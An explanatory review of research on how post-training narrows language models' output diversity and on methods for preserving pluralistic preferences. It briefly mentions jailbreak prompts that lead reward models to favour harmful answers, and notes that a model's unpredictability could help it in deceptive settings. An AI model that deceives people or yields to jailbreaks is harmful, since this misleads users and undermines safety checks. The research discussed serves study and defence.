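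When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. When asked for ten numbers at once, three of the four larger post-trained models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did. Their sequences still weren't truly random, because the models avoided repeats, as people do. Their sequences most often contained no repeats, whereas a random sequence of this kind most often contains three.

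A program can supply random numbers, so this failure matters little in itself, but it matters more in games where a predictable player loses. West and Potts had the models play against an opponent that knew the probability of each possible move. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
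|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu after all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own post-trained model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT caused much of the drop in hide and seek scores, and scores fell further in both games after DPO. Real opponents can't read a model's probabilities, so these losses are close to a worst case.

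West and Potts also held small poetry contests, in which people compared 15 poems on each of four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem every time, but it never won for pleasantness and won only one contest for overall preference. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08, so these raters apparently gave originality almost no weight, for or against. If preference raters generally judge this way, their ratings could narrow a model's writing in the same way as a taste for familiar text.

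Repetition in fiction may be easier to fix. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied 44,782 stories from 20 models, in which names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. Banning common names mostly led the models to repeat other names. Having a model write the story with blanks for the names, then fill them using Verbalized Sampling, worked much better. This reduced the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average, without retraining. The models could evidently produce more names than they normally used. The researchers didn't test whether the plots could become equally varied.

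Models that write training data for other models also need varied outputs, because a model trained on that data may learn the same patterns. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work that traced a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

### Matching the variety of a population

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether models can reproduce the spread of answers in a human population. They used the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. If $p_a$ is the share of people who give answer $a$, and $q_a$ is the model's probability of giving it, the *collision ratio* is

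$$R = \frac{\sum_a q_a^2}{\sum_a p_a^2}$$

If people split evenly between two answers, two people picked at random will agree half the time. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time has a collision probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so $R$ is 0.82 / 0.5 = 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are more uniform than the population's.

The researchers took questions from two US surveys, the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES), and from the international World Values Survey (WVS). They told each model to answer as someone with a given age, sex, education and other traits, then compared its answer probabilities with the answers of at least 60 real people from that group. All four models had already been through instruction training. The table shows their median collision ratios before any further training.

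| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Three models were much too uniform, while the smaller Qwen model was close to the human level. Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on individual people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, every median was within 10% of the human level, and with the full datasets all twelve medians were between 0.99 and 1.02. Smaller datasets sometimes moved a model further from the human level. The smaller Qwen model's ratio on the GSS, for example, rose from 0.99 to as high as 2.22 before it came back down.

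A model could have the right amount of variety and still give the wrong answers, so the researchers measured how much of a model's probability would have to move to different answers to match the human shares. After fine-tuning, the median fell from between 32% and 76%, depending on the model and survey, to between 6% and 11%.

The clearest cases of too much variety came from programming, where the researchers compared the structure of models' programs with that of accepted human solutions to the same problems. The two Qwen models started out more varied than the human solutions, with median ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, and fine-tuning on human programs raised these to 0.92 and 1.00. Gemma 3 fell from 1.64 to 0.97, and Gemma 2, which started close to the human level at 1.04, also ended at 0.97. But the measure included only programs that Python could parse. Before fine-tuning, these were 43%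 of the smaller Qwen model's outputs and 14% of the larger one's, so the high variety was measured on a minority of their outputs, which may be unusual.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human answers to the model's. A model that imitates a population closely enough must therefore produce answers about as varied as the population's. This guarantee doesn't cover preference training, whose target can itself be too narrow.

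### Still there, or taught again?

Recovery through fine-tuning doesn't show that the models had kept the ability, because the training data contained answers to the same survey questions, from the same kinds of people, as the test. The researchers held out some respondents, and the fine-tuned models also matched the variety in their answers well. But the models could still have learned the typical split on each question from the other respondents.

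Some evidence suggests that the models already knew how different groups answer before fine-tuning. On the GSS, 3,000 examples is about eight for each of the 376 questions, far too few to teach a model how hundreds of demographic groups answer each one. But a model can bring its collision ratio close to 1 just by becoming less certain, without learning much more about any group. Fine-tuning also changed less than 1% of each model's parameters, but that is still between 11 and 30 million numbers, more than enough to store the answer shares.

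A better test would fine-tune a model on some questions and measure how varied its answers are to unrelated ones. Skobelev and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on 1,000 survey records made a model's answers to other surveys more realistic overall, which suggests that some of the improvement carries over. Zhou and Li's experiment with supplied openings is stronger evidence that an ability survived, because it didn't change the model's parameters.

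### When narrowing is the purpose

For many uses, the base model's advantage over hundreds of attempts matters little, because someone who asks one question and can't check the answer needs the first attempt to be right. Most users would prefer the trained model in a case like MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, where Yue and colleagues found that training raised single-attempt accuracy from 34.5% to 76.3% and lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 95.4%.

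*Beyond Pass@k* treats reliability as part of ability. Its measure, Cover@τ, counts the problems on which at least a share τ of a model's answers are correct. In the earlier example with two problems, if τ is one half, the base model scores zero and the trained model scores one out of two.

Safety also depends on making some outputs very rare. If a model gives dangerous instructions in 1% of its answers to a harmful request, someone who tries 256 times has a 92% chance of getting them at least once. A developer would want the model's pass@256 on that request to be as low as possible. West and Potts similarly point out that the unpredictability that helps a model win games could also help it in competitive or deceptive settings.

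Rare answers are most valuable when someone can recognise a good one. If a developer plans to have a program test hundreds of a model's solutions and keep the one that works, even solutions that appear only once in a hundred attempts are worth preserving. Similarly, an editor choosing among twenty poems would find nineteen poor poems and one original one more useful than twenty pleasant, nearly identical ones.

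## Does feedback from more varied sources keep a model broad?

If raters with one taste push a model towards one kind of answer, raters with different tastes might keep it broad. If some reward short answers and others reward long, detailed ones, both kinds would stay in the training data. But the developer must then choose which answers to show raters, pool their choices, turn those into a reward and train the language model with it. Variety can be lost at any of these steps, and most experiments test only one of them.

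### Raters can only choose from what they see

Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, a rater who wants a religious one can only pick the least unsatisfying, and the data won't record that preference. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens often.

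The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with public speaking or a gift for a niece, and chose among four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers had picked the other three to express different values.

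For 70% of the requests, those values came from two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and individual autonomy. Each set had one answer from each end of a single dimension and one balanced answer. Choosing the traditional or survival answer scored 0, the balanced answer 0.5, and the secular-rational or self-expression answer 1. Each person's score was the average of their choices.

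The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to place each answer relative to the balanced one. People's scores varied widely within every country and looked similar across countries. In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions.

The survey probably overstates how much people differ. Each person made about 14 choices on the two dimensions together, or roughly seven on each if the choices were split evenly. Someone who picked at random among the three answers would score 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The models' scores covered all the requests, so chance affected them less. But chance doesn't explain why the models all leaned the same way. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi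 some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

A lean like this limits which preferences raters can express. When a model independently generated four answers to each request, at least one expressed traditional values for only 15% of requests, and at least one expressed survival values for 30%. Changing the temperature didn't reliably help, because more random wording doesn't necessarily bring in different values.

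Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked the model to write all four answers together and said the answers should "represent diverse values". They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the prompt named neither.

To test whether the candidate answers affect what a model can learn, the researchers had GPT-4o choose among answers to prompts from PRISM, the dataset of value-laden conversations, always favoring one kind of value. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model after training with SFT and DPO over answers from the original model.

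| Values the rater preferred | Independent answers from one model | Independent answers from 21 models | Deliberately different answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Asking one model for deliberately varied answers worked better than collecting answers from 21 models, presumably because the 21 models gave such similar answers. This held for nearly every combination of model, method and values. In one exception, the smaller model was shown examples of survival-oriented answers in its prompt, and it did slightly worse with examples from the deliberately varied set than with examples from the 21 models.

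The experiment shows that a preference is much easier to learn when the candidates differ in the relevant way. But each model learned from a single simulated rater with a fixed preference, and shifted toward that rater's values. The experiment didn't test whether a mixed group of raters would produce a model with a broad range of answers.

The researchers also used their sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the data show how opinion divides on a single prompt. The instructions asked people to follow their own preferences and ignore what the company might value. The researchers removed more than 350 people based on quality checks, which included whether a person could spot the only relevant answer in a set and give a sensible explanation for a choice.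 A careful person with unusual tastes can pass these checks, but a filter based on agreement might remove them.

Recruiting a representative pool was hard, even with pay of $28 to $90 an hour. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. Annotators also needed some English, which made it harder to recruit people with less education. The researchers selected 2,215 people who roughly matched their countries' age, gender and ethnic mix, but they couldn't balance education as well.

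### A varied pool can still produce one compromise

Once raters have seen varied answers, a developer usually trains a single reward model on all their choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what such a model learns when the choices depend on something that isn't among its inputs, such as who the rater is. They call this *hidden context*.

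They prove that the reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks it. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

Suppose three groups of raters judge a short, a medium and a long answer to the same request.

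| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Short | Medium | Long |
| 40% | Long | Medium | Short |
| 20% | Medium | Short | Long |

The medium answer beats each of the others 60:40, and the short answer beats the long one 60:40. The average win rates are therefore 60% for medium, 50% for short and 40% for long. The reward model gives the medium answer the highest score, although only a fifth of the raters liked it best.

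RLHF tends to amplify majorities. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes puts the medium answer about 0.27 points above the short one, and the short one about 0.27 above the long one. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often, then at the optimum with β = 1, the trained model gives the medium, short and long answers about 43%, 33% and 25% of the time. With β = 0.1, the shares are about 93%, 6% and 0.4%. The long answer almost disappears, even though 40% of the raters ranked it first.

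If a model can give only one answer, the compromise may well be the right one, since nobody in this example ranks it last. It is less suitable when users could see several answers or the model could find out what each user wants.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters disagree because of random errors of the same kind for every answer, the reward model generally still ranks answers by their average value to raters. The ranking can be distorted when some answers matter far more to some people than to others. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users come from wealthier families. These users mildly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to favour those answers, although the information matters greatly to the students who need it.

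Comparisons record which answer someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to vote tactically, for example by marking down a strong rival to their favourite.

### Keeping more than one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which a reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version gives answer A an average score $\mu_A$ and a spread $\sigma_A$. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

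$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If A's average is one point higher and both spreads are 0.5, about 92% of raters should prefer A. If both spreads are 2, the figure is 64%. The model can therefore represent an answer that is good on average but divides people.

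The researchers tested this on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels for the two criteria. The answers accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in scores on one half of the data and 77% on the other, but only 53% on the combined data, so the method had detected the difference in criteria.

The method also helped with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The rate fell to 13% with another version of the method, which scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

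This cautious scoring suits safety, but it wouldn't keep a model broad. It favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes, so it would push a model even further towards compromise on matters of taste. A developer who wanted variety would have to use the predicted spread differently, perhaps by holding back the reward on answers that divide people instead of penalising those answers.

Another approach is to train several reward models. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with a few reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices. They retrain each model on its assigned raters and repeat until the groups settle. The language model then trains to improve the result for whichever group is worst off:

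$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_g(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward model for group $g$. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate two groups with different preferences and varied the groups' relative sizes to show why a single reward model is inadequate. The table shows how often one reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of larger group to smaller | Larger group | Smaller group |
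|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

When one group had only twice as many raters as the other, the reward model predicted the smaller group's preferences no better than chance. Adding a few people with different tastes to a large pool of similar raters may therefore achieve very little if all their votes train the same reward model.

MaxMin-RLHF produced a language model that GPT-4 preferred to the starting model 54.5–60% of the time for each of the six groups tested. Models trained with one reward model on a 10:1 mixture won only 45–46% of the time for the smaller groups. But the groups used to train MaxMin's reward models were equal in size, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on an even mixture. The language model trained with that reward model won 52–56% of the time. The test had only 50 instructions,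 so chance could explain a gap of a few points.

In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted concise ones, and MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both. Those preferences were compatible, but no single answer can satisfy two groups that want opposite things. The objective rewards serving every group adequately, which a model can sometimes do by giving everyone the same answer, so the objective doesn't guarantee varied output.

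Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested the pooling of raters' preferences without training a language model. They simulated 60 raters in three equal groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. A single reward model for all the raters predicted 46.9% of their choices. When the researchers sorted the raters into three clusters and trained a separate reward model on each, accuracy rose to 67.9% and the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups fell from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

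The result fits the theory in direction, but two details are puzzling. The researchers attribute the single model's failure to a majority dominating two minorities, yet each group had 20 raters. The single model also did worse than a coin flip, which conflict between groups doesn't easily explain. The test set was small, with about 15 raters and perhaps 80 comparisons per group. Two groups' gains of 28 and 33 points are too large to dismiss as chance, but the third group's seven-point gain could be chance. The experiment is a useful illustration of how averaging can fail simulated raters, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens with real people.

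### Rewarding variety directly

A developer can also build variety into the training pairs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called DivPO, which generates many answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. The preferred answer is the most unusual of the high-scoring ones, and the rejected answer is the most common of the low-scoring ones. Training on these pairs with ordinary DPO then promotes answers that are both good and rare.

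The first test of DivPO asked models for a random person's name, birthplace and job. The original Llama model called more than 10% of these people Astrid. DivPO increased the variety of the details by up to 45.6% compared with DPO, and it increased diversity by 74.6% when the task was to choose keywords for stories.

These gains didn't carry over when Samuel, Chang and Iyyer tried their own implementation of DivPO on a wider range of prompts in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (2026). They suggest that post-training can remove whole kinds of answer from a model's usual outputs, so that no method of choosing among those outputs will bring them back. Human raters can't restore variety either when all the candidates are alike.

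In one of their examples, a post-trained Qwen model had to invent a monster for a game set underground. All ten attempts produced a translucent child spirit, with names like Hollow Echo and Hollow Glimmer. To recover other ideas, their method, ReDiPO, goes back to the base model:

1. For each of 5,535 prompts, it generates 16 answers with the base model and 16 with the post-trained model.
2. The post-trained model rewrites each base-model answer in its own style but keeps the subject.
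3. An AI judge removes unsafe answers. A reward model removes those that score more than 15% below the post-trained model's average for that prompt.
4. Each remaining answer gets a diversity score, which is one minus its cosine similarity to the most similar other answer.
5. The method pairs answers with similar rewards and labels the more unusual one as preferred. It keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in diversity.
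6. The post-trained model trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

So among answers of similar quality, ReDiPO rewards the least typical, whereas raters tend to prefer familiar text. The table shows the number of distinct answers in a set of samples on NoveltyBench, which tests whether repeated answers differ in substance.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | With DivPO | With ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
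| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO recovered 55% to 72% of the variety these models had lost. The recovery depended on how the researchers chose the pairs. When they paired OLMo's filtered answers at random, the score was 5.76, barely above the post-trained model's.

The loss in quality was small but uneven. Qwen's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, fell from 7.45 to 7.04, while the other two models improved slightly. Llama's accuracy on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, fell noticeably, from 74.3% to 68.4%, though ordinary DPO and DivPO lowered it further, to 64.5% and 60.4%. Scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult real requests, changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. All three models gave harmful answers slightly less often on a safety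 test, but the margins of error overlap.

Increasing diversity can do much more harm to quality and safety when a method controls quality less tightly. Samuel and colleagues compared ReDiPO with DDPO, which gives more weight to training pairs whose preferred answer is unusual. On a set of creative-writing prompts, DDPO reached 6.83 distinct answers and ReDiPO 5.88. But the DDPO model scored 5.29 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.38 for the ReDiPO model, and gave harmful answers to 29.6% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5%. The original model had done so for 4.2%, so in this setting ReDiPO may have made the model somewhat less safe too.

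ReDiPO also limits quality differences only loosely, allowing a gap of up to six points between the rewards of two paired answers. If those rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, an answer six points ahead should win more than 99% of comparisons. Some preferred answers could therefore be clearly worse than the rejected ones. About 30% of the Qwen rewrites that people checked didn't keep even part of the original subject, so some of the variety may not have come from the base model.

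ReDiPO's results show that preference training can widen the range of a model's outputs when the preference pairs reward variety, and that a developer can do this without recruiting anyone. ReDiPO didn't use a varied group of raters.

Better preference data may also come too late to prevent the largest losses of variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that much of the narrowing happened during SFT, before preference training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* addresses the narrowing from SFT by adding descriptions of meaning to pretraining documents, then preserving the range of those descriptions during later training. It reports that SFT reduces variety more in larger models.

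### One varied model or many tailored ones

A model can serve people with different tastes by giving varied answers to everyone, or by giving each person the kind of answer they want. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three aims in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works. *Overton pluralism* means covering the range of views people hold, *steerable pluralism* means following a stated perspective faithfully, and *distributional pluralism* means giving answers in the same proportions as a population would.

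In their example, a city is deciding whether to expand car-free streets. A model could set out the main positions, or argue from the perspective of someone with limited mobility when a user asks. It could also support expansion in half its answers if half the residents do. These three abilities require different tests, and success at one doesn't imply success at the others.

A steerable model could have broad capabilities even if it gave one user nearly the same answer every time, because it could give another user something quite different. A set of separate models for separate groups could also be broad even if each model were narrow. Measuring output diversity on a single fixed prompt would miss both kinds of breadth.

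*Forty Shades of Blue* describes a way to get different kinds of answers from a single model. During reinforcement learning, each prompt comes with a numbered setting, and the model learns to behave differently under each one. Training rewards diversity only if the answer is good enough, so the model can't earn the reward just by switching language or going off topic. Diversity rose by 29.1%, and performance on general tasks also improved. The numbers aren't assigned to groups of people, so the different answers are not meant to represent anyone's views.

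### Cost, noise and harmful preferences

Training on varied feedback can take a lot of computation. *MPO* (2025) points out that MaxMin-RLHF requires several reward models as well as reinforcement learning, and that balancing competing goals makes training unstable. Other steps are less demanding. Asking for different candidate answers takes one extra instruction, and each ReDiPO training run took at most about five hours on a single graphics processor, although the models were small.

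More variety can also mean more bad data. *DIVE* (2025) reports that choosing training examples only for diversity could make a model less accurate, perhaps because this favoured poor answers that were unusual. It therefore removes outliers before selecting for diversity, and ReDiPO similarly filters for quality first. Attention checks like those for Community Alignment screen out bad data from human raters without requiring the raters to agree.

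A harder objection is that some minority preferences are harmful. MaxMin-RLHF gives priority to the worst-off group, however small it is and whatever its preferences are. If that group preferred abusive answers, the model would be trained to produce them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The usual reply is to set limits first and allow variety within them, as ReDiPO does by removing unsafe answers before it scores diversity. But someone still has to set those limits, and on contested questions they can exclude legitimate views too.

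Tailoring answers to groups risks stereotyping them. Wu and Bodhwani note that a model can respond to a demographic label by exaggerating differences that real members of the group don't show. They recommend using such labels to define and check a population, without assuming that its members share a viewpoint. The Community Alignment survey supports this advice. People differed far more within countries than between them, so a separate model for France would have missed most of the variation.

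A model can also match a population's overall preferences while misrepresenting every group in it. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second still gets the overall 50% right. MaxMin-RLHF infers groups from people's choices, so it doesn't need demographic labels, but it can only find differences that show up in the comparisons.

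### Do these methods reach people with unusual opinions?

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms, most built to predict individual ratings, on 46 English datasets. Predictions were worse for people who disagreed more with other raters, even though modeling each rater separately should help most with people whose views a majority vote would discard. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the average squared error rose by about 2.5% of the squared length of the rating scale, or about 250 on a scale from 0 to 100.

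The number of ratings a person had given made no clear difference to the error, so collecting more from each unusual rater may not solve the problem. Part of the error may be unavoidable, because some people disagree with others by rating carelessly or inconsistently, and no algorithm could predict them well. The study didn't use repeat ratings to separate these people from those with stable but unpopular opinions.

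Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset makers who want accurate predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement among raters. This could well raise average accuracy, but partly by discouraging the unusual judgements that these methods are meant to preserve.

Existing measures of diversity may also miss some kinds of sameness. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that stories' openings and emotional arcs became less varied even after training with methods meant to preserve diversity. Its preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences that are only implicit in the feedback. A story about a miner and one about a ballerina can have very different embeddings even if both open the same way and move from loss to hope. ReDiPO's diversity score also relies on embeddings, so it could be high for two such stories.
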